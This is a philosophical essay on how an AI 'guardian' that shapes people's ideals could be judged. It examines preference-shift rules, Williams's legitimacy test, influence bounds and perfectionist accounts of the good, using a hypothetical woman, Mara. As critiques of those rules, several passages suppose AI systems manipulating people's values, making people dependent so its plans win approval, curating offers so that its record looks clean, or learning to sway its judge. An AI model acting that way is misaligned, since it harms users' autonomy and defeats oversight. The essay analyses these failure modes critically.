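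A simpler objection also applies to a guardian that builds character: its trials are meant to change people, including how they understand their own ideals. At forty, Mara may think of patience as gritting her teeth while her apprentice argues. After two years with him, she may think of it as being curious about why he disagrees. If her starting ideal were the only standard, this change would not count as progress, and the guardian might even have to prevent it.

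Mara's earlier ideals can still count against a trial. An expedition can't have influenced what she says just before it begins, and the guardian can't change her answer afterwards. If she would be horrified by the person the guardian expects her to become, it has a strong reason not to send her. However, this protects her only from influence that comes after she is asked. If the guardian raised her from birth, she had no ideals before it began to shape her.

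### The self the guardian never influenced

Instead of going back to an earlier Mara, we could imagine how she would have developed without the guardian. The natural-shifts rule scores each step by the states of mind the person might have been in by then if the AI had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at any step. $P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ is the probability that the person would then be in state of mind $\theta$ at step $t$. The standard changes as Mara would have changed without the AI's influence, so this rule doesn't hold her to the ideals she had at forty.

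Suppose that without the guardian she would have a 70% chance of admiring patience at fifty and a 30% chance of admiring courage. A season in the hut then scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, and an expedition scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, so the guardian should narrowly prefer the hut. If the chance of courage is 40%, the hut scores 4.0 and the expedition 5.2, so the guardian should choose the expedition. That will certainly make her courageous, although she would probably have stayed patient if left alone. A small change in the forecast of how she would have developed without the guardian can therefore decide what kind of person she becomes. The rule doesn't help Derek either, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone, so his AI should still make him a poet.

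The constrained rule prevents this by forbidding the AI to alter the course of the person's ideals at all. It allows only policies $\pi$ that satisfy

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\xi^\theta$ is the whole sequence of states of mind. Among these policies, it picks the one with the highest momentary score. If Mara would have stayed patient anyway, the guardian may send her to the hut but never on an expedition. This seems a sensible result for her, but the same rule would stop a teacher from giving a pupil a new interest. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, it leaves the AI nothing to do, and Diana stays on her sofa. They also point out that both rules give up the chance that an AI might help people improve on the ideals they would have reached alone.

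### The missing baseline

Both rules need a baseline, the course a person's ideals would have taken without the guardian. Such a baseline is hard to find even for a recommender system, as Carroll and others explained in an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Researchers can use data from one system to predict how users' preferences would develop if a new system took over today. But the old system has already influenced those users, so researchers can't tell from this prediction what the users would have wanted if the new system had served them from the start.

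A guardian that arrives when Mara is forty can at least study the forty years she lived without it. If it raised her, it has no such years to study, and if it raised everyone, it also has no uninfluenced people to compare her with. The guardian would then probably have to forecast her uninfluenced ideals itself, and so would supply the standard for judging its own work.

It is also unclear what the guardian should forecast. If it vanished tonight, the trams would stop and food would run short, and Mara might soon admire anyone who could find bread. If it had never existed, her parents might never have met. If it had run the trams and fed the city but chosen no stories or teachers for her, her unhurried neighbours would still have praised patience. People who study how social media feeds amplify content have a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues list studies that compare a feed with chronological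 posts, other recommender systems, random recommendations or no platform at all, and note that researchers still disagree about which comparison is best.

Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting how far the AI's influence may depart from a chosen reference, such as the influence a human tutor would have. They recognise that the right reference depends on a person's culture and stage of development. This could work as a safety limit, but somebody would have to choose the tutor, and a tutor who admired boldness would set a different limit from one who admired patience.

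Even if we could establish that Mara would have been bold without the guardian, it isn't obvious that the bold Mara's ideals should be the standard. She might have learned boldness from an uncle who laughed at her whenever she cried, or from motorcycle advertisements. People's values also change when no AI is talking to them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the priorities of a comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot shifted too, though less and in a different direction. Without the guardian, Mara would still be subject to other influences, which might not be wiser or kinder.

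A comparison with people who have no guardian could still show how much a guardian changes those who do. Suppose a guardian works in half the schools in a city, and after ten years nearly all its pupils admire patience, while children in the other schools admire many different qualities. Parents would have good reason to ask what it had been doing. They would know that it had influenced its pupils a great deal, but not which children had the better ideals.

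### Agreement among possible selves

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing one self as the judge. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as inaction according to every state of mind the person could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total when $\theta$ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of a suggestion by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would require people to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. He offered this as a stricter alternative to the test Paul and Sunstein discuss, in which people judge the nudge only afterwards.

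To apply the rule to Mara, we need a value for an unplanned life, in which the guardian sets her no trials. Suppose she values it at 3 per period, or 15 over five periods, whether she admires patience or courage. Suppose also that the guardian must plan all five periods or none.

| Expeditions in five periods | Total for patient Mara | Total for courageous Mara | At least 15 for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
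| 0 | 30 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 26 | 14 | No |
| 2 | 22 | 23 | Yes |
| 3 | 18 | 32 | Yes |
| 4 | 14 | 41 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | No |

Only plans with two or three expeditions pass. Courageous Mara would rather have had no guardian than a plan with fewer than two, and patient Mara would rather have had no guardian than a plan with more than three. The guardian gains nothing by converting her, because patient Mara's marks still count after she changes.

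This rule also avoids the doubtful comparison between one Mara's 10 and the other's 6, since each compares only her own totals. If we halved all of courageous Mara's values, including the value of her unplanned life, the same plans would pass. The rule forbids the year of carrying stones up and down a hill, since patient Mara or courageous Mara could veto it even if an obedient Mara favoured it.

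Patient Mara might still feel cheated. Her favourite plan, five seasons in the hut, fails because of a courageous Mara who would never exist if the guardian followed that plan. Both plans that pass turn her into the courageous Mara.

The rule also doesn't settle which of the two plans to choose. Carroll and colleagues add a condition called Pareto efficiency, which rejects a passing plan if another passing plan is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. This condition can't decide between them, because patient Mara prefers two expeditions and courageous Mara prefers three. In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule allows the AI to push Taylor either way, and the AI's choice determines which Taylor will exist. They suggest that methods for combining different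 people's preferences might divide the gains fairly between the selves, but leave this to future work.

The totals also ignore the order of the trials, so the rule makes three seasons in the hut followed by two expeditions equally good as a plan with the expeditions first. If Mara starts with the hut, the scores she gives each period as she lives through it add up to 3 × 6 + 2 + 10 = 30. If she starts with the expeditions, they add up to 2 + 10 + 3 × 1 = 15, because she spends the last three seasons in a hut she no longer wants to be in.

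### Which selves, and compared with what

Suppose an unplanned life is worth 6 a period under either ideal, or 30 in all. Patient Mara then accepts only the plan with no expeditions, which courageous Mara rejects because she gives it 5. No plan passes, so the guardian must do nothing. This may be right, since there is less excuse for arranging hardships when people are already doing well. Carroll and colleagues say that if an AI can find nothing unambiguously good to do, people should consider whether to build it at all. Kanwal and Tran think the rule would often lead to inaction in practice, and they see this as a reason to look for a less cautious one.

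If an unplanned life is worth only 1 per period, or 5 in total, every plan in the table passes, even five expeditions. A guardian could therefore get almost anything approved by making people helpless without it. To prevent this, we would have to compare its plans with a better alternative than its sudden disappearance, and nobody knows how to choose that baseline either.

The result also depends on which of Mara's possible selves have a veto. Suppose she could come to admire ease, and would then value any trial at 0 and an unplanned life at 3. If that self has a veto, the guardian may not set Mara any trials. A test that counts only her selves before and after a trial would allow more trials. Five seasons in the hut would leave Mara patient, so she would approve of them both before and after, by 30 to 15, and the test would not consider whether a courageous Mara would approve.

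Carroll and colleagues count every state of mind that has some chance of arising under some policy. A superintelligence might be able to turn Mara into almost anyone, including someone who hated doctors. It would then need this possible Mara's permission to set the actual Mara's broken leg. Under this rule, the more ways a guardian can change people, the less it may do for them, whereas a test of later approval restricts a more skilful guardian less. Excluding the doctor-hater because only brainwashing could produce her would require a view about which ways of forming an ideal are legitimate, and the rule was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

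The rule is more useful for stopping trials than for approving them. A guardian could check a plan against a few very different people Mara might plausibly become. If all of them would rather the guardian did nothing, it is hard to see on whose behalf it could go ahead. This check would rule out trials that only a convert could welcome, without requiring a complete list of Mara's possible selves.

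A plan that passes may still change someone by bad means. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. The rule selects this policy, although Carroll and colleagues are unsure whether it is acceptable.

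They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent preferences about being changed. Mara's marks cover seasons in the hut and on the ice, but not the loss of her ideal. If patient Mara counted that loss as −8, her total for two expeditions would fall from 22 to 14, and none of the plans would pass.

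## Can the way ideals were formed supply the standard?

The rules that Carroll and colleagues compare depend on what a person would value in one state of mind or another, but ignore how she came to be in that state. That is why one of the rules would let an AI frighten Charlie into drinking more water. We could instead disregard a person's approval if the guardian produced it. The philosopher Bernard Williams worked out a principle of this kind for governments.

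### Power that produces its own support

*Truth and Truthfulness* (Williams, 2002) considers a society in which one group has more power than another. The weaker group generally believes a story that justifies this arrangement, though with some grumbling. Williams holds that if the basic cause of their belief is the stronger group's power, their acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate. *Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi, 2024) quotes a shorter version of this claim from a posthumous essay by Williams, which says that accepting a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that is supposedly being justified.

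Williams also proposes a test. Suppose the weaker group "were to understand properly how they came to hold this belief". Would they still hold it? The answer depends on which other beliefs they use to decide. If they use only their present ones, Williams thinks almost anything will pass. An obedient Mara would learn that her guardian had trained her to obey, and she would be grateful for the training. If outsiders supply the beliefs instead, the test only repeats what the outsiders already thought. So Williams starts from people's present beliefs and imagines them questioning these beliefs step by step. In Mara's case, the steps might be:

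1. Mara believes that her guardian treats her well.
2. She believes this largely because her trials serve an ideal that the guardian taught her.
3. She can trust its choice of ideal only if it was a good guardian to begin with.
4. A bad guardian might also have taught her patience, since patient people complain less.

By the fourth step, Mara's approval has lost its value as evidence. The guardian may be excellent, but she would have to find that out in some other way. Williams contrasts this with school mathematics. Teachers have no obvious reason to teach false theorems, and pupils get some idea from their lessons of how to find out the truth for themselves. Mara can check some of what she learned about patience, because she can see that careful repairs last longer, but she has no similar way to check the guardian.

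Mara could meet Christman's historical condition, because her past doesn't alienate her from patience, and still get stuck at step 4, which concerns how good her evidence is.

In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, Newey (2019) objects that we can't say clearly what people would have accepted without the power in question. A citizen whose government indoctrinated him might have supported it anyway, and Mara might have come to admire patience without a guardian. But the test in *Truth and Truthfulness* changes only what people know about the past, not the past itself, and we can tell Mara her history.

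It is also hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power, as Williams admits in a passage quoted in *Political realism as ideology critique* (Prinz and Rossi, 2017). The guardian never threatened Mara, and the old clockmaker also helped to make her patient. This difficulty matters less if we ask only whether her approval is good evidence, because evidence can lose its value by degrees.

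### Knowledge or domination

Aytac (2021) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that Williams's principle detects circular reasoning, rather than the subtle coercion Williams wanted it to expose. People who trust their rulers only because the rulers trained them to are taking the rulers' word for the rulers' reliability. That is a fault in how they form beliefs, and it can occur even when nobody dominates them.

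Aytac imagines a ruler who discriminates against a group of outsiders. The insiders come to identify with the ruler, and only for that reason think the ruler's power is justified. Their acceptance fails Williams's principle, because the ruler's power produced it. Yet Aytac thinks the ruler has not dominated the insiders. He compares them to a citizen who feels safer, perhaps too safe, after a police officer arrests a violent man. The arrest influences her, but the officer coerces only the man. Aytac therefore adds the condition that people's acceptance fails to count only if the power that produced it is also a power over them, directly or indirectly.

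This may improve a theory of when states are legitimate, but it would make the principle less useful for judging guardians. Suppose the guardian sends harsh trials to a nearby town where people admire boldness, and Mara's neighbours respond by becoming proud of their patience. Mara comes to share their pride and approves of the guardian more than ever. The guardian has done nothing to her, but her approval is as poor a guide as it would be if the guardian had trained her. To judge whether approval is good evidence, we need a principle about knowledge, even if that principle is a poor test of domination.

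Rossi also prefers a principle about knowledge. In his version, the powerful should not influence people's beliefs in ways that let the powerful judge their own affairs. If a patriarchal family teaches its children that "father knows best", the children's belief is no sign that he does. Rossi compares this to a journal editor who knowingly relies on a scholar's review of her own paper. The scholar may understand the paper's weaknesses better than anyone, but the procedure is unreliable, and the editor would be reckless to use it.

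Rossi also discusses an opposing view from Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, who follow the sociologist Max Weber in arguing that power can be legitimate even if it produces its own acceptance. They care whether rulers act in line with the community's values and whether people see them doing so. Greene values the stability this brings with little brutality or intimidation, and Mara's city has the same stability. Rossi replies that power which generates its own support distorts people's understanding of their society, so they may be unable to tell real political order from successful domination. The peace in Mara's city may still be worth having, but she can't use it to work out which kind of guardian she has.

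### Does a benevolent guardian have a cause of its own?

We usually distrust judges in their own cause because they stand to gain. In his general statement of the principle, Williams says we have no reason to keep a moral belief if we learn that we hold it only because of somebody's power and that our holding it serves their interest. Aytac quotes this sentence without the part about interest, and Rossi says it doesn't matter whose interests a belief serves. A guardian that wanted nothing for itself might therefore fall outside Williams's wording but not Rossi's.

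Even a selfless guardian has some stake in Mara's approval, because if it believes that its care is good for her, it will want her to accept that care. If it would step aside as soon as it thought it was doing harm, it would still be a bad judge of its own work. Its good intentions would stop it from cheating, but it would probably miss the same error twice, like a scholar who cares only about the truth but reviews her own paper. If the guardian overrates patience, for example, it will teach Mara to admire patience and then judge her trials a success, and she will agree.

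### What survives of an ordinary upbringing

Parents and teachers have power over children, so the principle might seem to discard almost everything people learn at home or at school. Newey points out that coercive teaching doesn't invalidate Boyle's law about gases. Williams agrees that many beliefs from compulsory schooling pass his test. Good teachers replace compulsion with other kinds of persuasion, and he calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". Aytac is more suspicious of indoctrination in compulsory schools because it depends on force, such as the threat to take children from parents who keep them at home.

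The principle discards much less if we apply it only to power holders' justifications of their own power. Mara can then keep her ideal of patience, and a man whose father taught him to admire discipline can keep admiring it. He should hesitate only before concluding that the discipline he gained justifies his father's strictness.

Rossi accepts the more radical result that his argument casts doubt on many widely accepted structures, from states to families, and he regards this as a strength. But he wants to reduce rather than eliminate the effects of power on people's beliefs, and he expects less distortion where people have more equal power. By that measure, most parents are less of a problem than a guardian would be, because their children will one day be their equals, while Mara will never be her guardian's equal.

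### What a tainted origin proves

A critic could say that this approach commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of its merits. Suppose Mara finds out that her apprentice set a clock by guesswork. She shouldn't conclude that the clock is wrong, but she has lost her reason to think it is right, and she should check another one. Learning how she came to approve of her guardian similarly removes support for her belief that the guardian treats her well, without showing that the belief is false. Rossi gives a similar answer to the charge, arguing that debunking a story told in support of an institution is a reason to withdraw that support, but that nothing directly follows about the institution itself.

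Williams goes further and thinks that people who have lost their reason to accept that a system is just have a reason to reject it, because they now see it only as one group's power over another. That seems too quick if better evidence might turn up. But a trial hurts, so it needs a justification in the meantime. If Mara's approval was the only thing in favour of her eight-month wait, the guardian should find a better argument or send the gear. A harmless taste the guardian had given her, such as a liking for marmalade, would not need that kind of justification.

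An ideal's history can also count in its favour. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, uses the term "genealogical anxiety" for the worry that a belief will lose its standing once we learn of its accidental origins. She explains Williams's view that a history can relieve this anxiety if people with the old outlook and people with the new one both have reason to see the change as an improvement. Williams thinks that science has such a history and that liberal politics doesn't, because supporters of the monarchies that liberalism replaced had no reason of their own to welcome it. Srinivasan objects that he compares scientific theories only with their close ancestors, but liberalism with much more distant rivals.

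For a single person, it seems fair to compare a new ideal with the one she gave up. If Mara at twenty was proud of her impatience but hated seeing her repairs fail, she already had a reason to welcome patience, and her winter in the hut looks more like teaching. If she cared only about speed, she had no such reason. The comparison can't be made for Mara at six, because she had no earlier ideal.

### Four conditions on a guardian

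Williams and Rossi wrote about human societies, but their arguments suggest that people's approval of an AI guardian could count as evidence in its favor only if the guardian disclosed its influence, let people refuse its trials without penalty, preserved other sources of ideals, and had someone else judge the trials.

Disclosure weakens the link between the guardian's influence and Mara's approval, because she has to know about an influence before she can discount it. Disclosure is the opposite of Hick's epistemic distance. The guardian would have to tell her about both the stories it chose when she was six and this year's late gear, and explain how it expected each to affect her. But a much more capable guardian could disclose everything and still keep her approval. It could give her ten million accurate pages, or choose the accurate summary that it predicted would trouble her least. It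 could also tell her when she was seven, so that by forty its influence would seem as ordinary as a teacher's. Other people should therefore read the record too, especially people the guardian didn't raise.

If Mara is free to refuse trials, she can admire patience without having to accept every hardship that might make her more patient. The guardian must not delay her deliveries or turn cold when she says no. Even without such punishment, she may feel penalized for refusing, because refusing a test of patience can feel like impatience, and so like failing to live up to her own ideal.

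A guardian could also avoid refusals by predicting them. Suppose it has 100 trials in mind, of which Mara would refuse 30. If it knows which ones, it can offer her only the other 70 and truthfully report that she has never refused a trial. This is considerate, but we can learn nothing about the guardian from her record, because a bad guardian could produce the same one. We would learn more from her answers if someone else chose which of the 100 trials to offer her.

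The third condition concerns the guardian's influence on what Mara admires, which comes earlier in the loop. If she knows people with other ideals, she is more likely to question her own. Williams remarks that the questioning he describes often starts with an influence from outside a relatively closed society. For Mara, that influence might come from sailors, a religious community or a school run by people who dislike the guardian.

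A guardian that chose which of these people Mara met would keep control, just as it would by choosing the dinner guests under Hohl's conditions. It could make sure that the boldest person she knew was also the most foolish. Aytac's insiders also suggest that if the guardian treated patient and bold people differently, having bold people nearby might only make Mara more loyal to her own side. Counting the alternatives is therefore a poor way to check this condition.

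Separating the roles would prevent the guardian from using approval it had produced as evidence that it had done well. One system or group of people would help Mara form her ideals, another would set her trials, and a third would judge them. But trials can change what people admire, so whoever sets them also helps to form ideals.

Separating the judging is easier, though even this could fail. Three AIs that one company trained on the same data might share the same mistakes, and a superintelligent AI that sets the trials could learn what persuades the judge. If it also arranges the judge's life, it can win the judge's approval as it can anyone else's.

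All four conditions therefore depend on people the guardian has not shaped and cannot easily manage. Rossi's point about equality suggests that limiting a guardian's power over any one person may do more good than adding rules for an all-powerful one. For example, several guardians with different makers could share the work, provided they didn't simply cooperate with one another.

### Limits on how far an AI may move people

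Instead of regulating how an AI influences people, we could limit how far it may change them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. One is reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$\tau$ is the whole course of events, and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end of it. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is with those events at that point, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the constraint allows. Kanwal and Tran want to allow experiences that people find hard at the time but later affirm. But this is another test of later endorsement, so a guardian could meet it by changing Mara until she approved. Kanwal and Tran mention that the constraint could instead require her endorsement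 over a period of time, but they use the end point for simplicity.

If the guardian is trying to raise the obedient Mara, who will endorse everything it did, the other four constraints would have to prevent this.

Inner coherence means limited conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Like Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, it favours the obedient Mara, who at every level wants to obey, over the patient Mara, who often longs to snap at her apprentice.

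Epistemic integrity forbids the AI from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate if those beliefs affect her preferences. The guardian therefore couldn't falsely tell Mara that a strike had delayed the gear. But Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from this constraint, so the guardian could teach her to admire obedience as long as it didn't lie to her. It also wouldn't have to correct mistakes she had already made, such as thinking that nobody chose her childhood stories.

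Kanwal and Tran describe empowerment only in words, as keeping a person's options open when the AI is unsure what she wants. This includes preserving her ability to develop new beliefs and preferences. The protection weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and a guardian that has shaped Mara since childhood will be very confident about what she wants.

Bounded influence offers more protection. It limits the distance $d$ between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

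$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

At each step $t$, this distance may not exceed a maximum $\delta_{\max}$, and the sum over all steps may not exceed a budget $B$. Suppose Mara's ideals lie on a line from 0, complete independence, to 1, complete obedience. Under the baseline she would stay at 0.2, and $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.1. The guardian may then move her no further than 0.3, whatever the final Mara would say. It cannot make her an obedient person at 0.9, so the Mara who gives the final endorsement must be fairly similar to the person she would have been under the baseline. To this extent, bounded influence makes up for the weakness of reflective endorsement.

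A lasting change uses up more of the budget the earlier it is made. If each step is a year, a shift of 0.1 that lasts from age twenty to sixty uses up 40 × 0.1 = 4, while the same shift from fifty to sixty uses up only 1. With a budget of 2, the guardian could make this change to Mara at fifty but not at twenty. This may be sensible if early influence is more serious, but it also penalises good teachers whose lessons last.

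The formula also has a loophole because it compares averages. Suppose a second line runs from 0, complete patience, to 1, complete boldness, and the baseline Mara would be at 0.5. The guardian tosses a coin to decide whether to make her completely patient or completely bold. Her expected position is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero, even though either result moves her as far as possible. We could close this loophole by measuring the distance for each outcome before averaging.

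The baseline is harder to set. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve harms such as addiction or violence. A guardian that raised Mara may also have to supply the baseline itself. If it says she would have been at 0.8 on the line from independence to obedience without its influence, the obedient Mara at 0.9 is within the limit.

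## Can an account of what is good for people replace their endorsement?

The most direct way out of the loop is to ask whether a trial develops traits that are good for Mara, whatever she thinks of them. If patience is good for people, that counts in favour of the eight-month wait, no matter who taught her to admire patience. Malnutrition, similarly, is bad for someone even if a guardian has taught her to be content with too little food.

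This approach is perfectionism, which the guardian tried to avoid by letting Mara supply the ideal.

### Accounts of a good human life

According to *Prudential Perfectionism*, traditional perfectionism holds that the good for any kind of thing is to flourish as that kind of thing. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka applies this to human beings. He identifies human nature with our bodies, the theoretical rationality we use to form beliefs, and the practical rationality we use to form intentions and act on them. In his view, a life is better the more fully it develops these.

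Hurka measures rationality largely by structure. Plans count for more if they extend further in time and if many small aims serve a few large ones. Mara's restoration of a tower clock scores well because each tooth she files serves a wheel and each wheel serves the clock. Waiting eight months for a gear scores badly unless she puts the wait to use. Hurka's account can therefore count against a trial that Mara endorses.

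Hurka's account of what is good for people also gives the guardian a reason to leave Mara's options open. If she picks clock repair from ten careers, she has chosen that career and also turned down nine others. Hurka thinks this exercises practical rationality more than taking the only career available. So in the case where no ship would take Mara on, she lost something, even if she was soon glad to be ashore.

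However, Hurka wants people to develop as far as possible, and sets no level that counts as enough. This matters more for a superintelligence than for a government, because a superintelligence could always think of another trial. If Mara wanted to spend her seventies sitting in her garden, the guardian would always have a reason to send her back to the hut.

Martha Nussbaum's account does set such a level. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and practical reason, which is the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on one's life. In her view, a just society brings everyone up to a threshold in each. She mostly asks for real opportunities, and leaves adults free not to use them. Someone with plenty of food may fast, which is very different from starving. Nussbaum gives the example of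 Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. The men earned more and could be promoted, but Jayamma did not protest, because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum doesn't think her acceptance made the arrangement fair.

Nussbaum's list would mainly give a guardian minimum thresholds to protect. It would rule out trials that ruined Mara's health or left her without friends, but it gives little reason to set trials for an adult who is already above every threshold.

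Serene Khader uses a similar floor to define adaptive preferences. She starts with what the person prefers, whereas Elster looked for closed options and Enoch for injustice. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that hinder basic flourishing, and the person would probably give it up after examining it in better conditions. She wants people from different cultures to work out together what basic flourishing includes. She thinks development workers should treat such a preference as a reason to talk with the person rather than simply override it.

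*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that the label "adaptive preference" covers several states of mind, and that the differences matter in practice. Suppose an obedient Mara says she is happy to carry stones up and down a hill for a year. She may value obedience, think she has no better option, or fear what she would lose by refusing. If she thinks she has no better option, telling her about others might be enough, but this would do little if she values obedience.

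Khader's definition covers the woman who gives away her food but not Mara's patience, however the guardian produced it, because Mara is healthy, skilled and well fed, and grew up in conditions that favour basic flourishing.

### Who chooses the virtues now?

Under Hurka's account, the guardian would choose virtues for people after all. It would give trials even to a neighbour who admires an easy life, because developing his rationality would be good for him whether or not he cared about it.

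Terlazzo makes this complaint even about Nussbaum's floor, arguing that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences is perfectionist and shows people only one of the two kinds of respect that an acceptable account would. Jayamma's case suggests why someone might worry. Offering her training and equal pay leaves her to decide what to do with them, but calling her acceptance a defect judges how she has come to terms with her life.

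We could soften the standard by tying it to what people value, as *Adaptive preferences* (2012) does for the basic minimum that everyone should have. If the minimum ignored people's own conceptions of the good, there would be a moral reason to force them to live lives they don't value. The chapter therefore defines the minimum as achieving a project that the person values. This removes that reason for force but brings back the original problem, because patient Mara values her repairs, bold Mara values her rescues, and obedient Mara may value carrying her stones.

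The guardian might also influence the account of what is good. Nussbaum hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can agree on her list, and Khader relies on deliberation across cultures. If a guardian raised everyone taking part, it would be partly responsible for their agreement about flourishing, just as it is for Mara's approval. A list written before there were guardians, such as Nussbaum's, would avoid this. But people would still have to interpret the list, for example by deciding whether a close relationship with a guardian counts as affiliation, and the guardian might have shaped their views on that too.

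### Mistaken by whose standard?

When a guardian overrules Mara for her own good, it treats her judgement as mistaken. Ben-Moshe asks in *Internal and External Paternalism* what standard makes such a judgement a mistake. In one example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, and a doctor gives it to him anyway because society considers the patient's religious beliefs mistaken. This is external paternalism because the standard comes from outside the patient.

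The other example is Mr. R., who is paralysed from the neck down after falling from a horse. A few days later he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. But two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse, because the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by. Refusing would be internal paternalism, since the standard is Mr. R.'s own judgement under suitable conditions. Ben-Moshe thinks this kind is easier to justify, because it protects what the person really values.

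Mara begs for her gear on a bad evening, and the guardian withholds it. This is internal paternalism if the guardian does so for the sake of her patience, and external paternalism if it does so because Hurka's account favours long projects.

Suppose Mr. R.'s doctor had spent the ten years before the accident teaching him to value life above all else. Refusing his request would still be internal paternalism, because the values would still be his. The distinction depends only on whose values they are, regardless of who instilled them. A guardian could therefore get the easier justification by shaping Mara's values first and overruling her later.

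Ben-Moshe describes two versions of a person whose judgements could supply an internal standard. The true self holds her deepest and most stable judgements, and evidence for these usually comes from her past. The ideal self is who she would be with more imagination or more coherent values, for which the evidence is usually in her future. Mara's guardian has influenced her past and will influence her future, so neither source of evidence is independent of the guardian.

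A second, more helpful distinction is whether the person could come to recognise the standard's authority by deliberating, or only through some non-rational conversion, if at all. A standard can come from outside Mara's values and still be one she could recognise by deliberating. For example, frostbite that cripples her hands is bad for her whatever the guardian taught her to admire, and she could work this out from what she could no longer do. This seems the best kind of standard for a guardian, because it doesn't consist of judgements the guardian shaped, but Mara can still question it. It does require that she be able to deliberate well.

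### A life as a performance

Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who proposed later consent) denies that an external standard can determine what is good for people without their endorsement. "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990) compares two models of a good life. On the impact model, a life is good because of its effects on the world, as Alexander Fleming's was because of penicillin. On the challenge model, which Dworkin prefers, living well means responding skilfully to the challenge of one's circumstances. Such a life has the kind of value a difficult dive has, which remains after the ripples have gone.

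This model seems to suit trials, but it also limits what they can achieve. We don't give a performer credit for something she was struggling to avoid and would not recognise as good even afterwards. Dworkin concludes that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it. A misanthrope's life is not much better for being loved if he thinks the love worthless. So if Mara saw no value in patience, making her patient would not improve her life. Endorsement is not enough on its own, though, because Dworkin thinks people can be wrong about what is good for them.

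In some cases, it is hard to believe that something is good for a person only if they endorse it. If a man despises friendship, but one friend's visits have kept him sane for thirty years, the friendship has surely done him some good. The condition is also unclear when people change their minds. If Mara endorses patience from thirty to fifty and rejects it at sixty, we need to know which view determines whether those twenty years were good for her, and we can't learn that by comparing her life to a performance.

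Dworkin expects a paternalist to answer that people may come to endorse what others force on them, and he partly agrees. In "Liberal Community" (1989), he mentions children whose parents make them practise music. They will probably be glad of it later, and if not, they have lost little. But in "Foundations of Liberal Equality" he adds that endorsement doesn't count if the means used to secure it made the person less able to reflect on the merits of the change. Threats of punishment corrupt people's judgement, so even a sincere conversion would not show that the threats had improved anyone's life.

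*Liberalism and Paternalism*, a 1994 critique of Dworkin, calls his limits on this kind of endorsement arbitrary. It adds that he concentrates on profound convictions, although people often hold fairly unreflective ones, and that the law inevitably helps to shape what people believe. The point about shaping beliefs applies even more strongly to a guardian that meets Mara when she is six. But the condition about reflection does not seem arbitrary. If the guardian won Mara's approval by damaging her judgement, that approval would be weaker evidence that the change was good.

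The condition allows a good deal of influence. The guardian could argue for patience, tell Mara true stories about patient people or introduce her to the old clockmaker. The condition rules out threatening her, hypnotising her or keeping up a hardship until she is too tired to object. Her winter in the mountain hut is a borderline case, because it may have worn her down. A psychologist could look for signs of exhaustion in her reasoning without asking whether she approved of the winter, so the guardian could not pass the test just by making her grateful.

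### Sharpening her judgement while steering it

Suppose the guardian improves Mara's reasoning until she spots eight out of ten bad arguments instead of four. During the same years, it chooses the good arguments she hears and the admirable people she meets, knowing that she will end up admiring patience. It could have taught her to reason just as well while leading her to admire boldness instead.

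This guardian meets Dworkin's condition because it has not lessened her ability to reflect. It would fail if it had improved her judgement about everything except patience, because the condition concerns her ability to assess the particular change. But if she can examine patience as well as she can examine boldness, and finds good reasons for both, the guardian can steer her towards either and still meet the condition.

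Dworkin offers the condition as only part of an account of when endorsement counts, so meeting it may not be enough. His reply to paternalists who want to remove bad options from a culture, so that nobody is tempted by them, suggests what is missing. He argues that a challenge does not become more valuable because other people have narrowed and simplified it in advance, even if the person facing it never finds out. Working out what challenge one's life presents is part of living well. A guardian that arranges Mara's childhood so that she will favor patience has done part of this work for her, even if it has also taught her to think.

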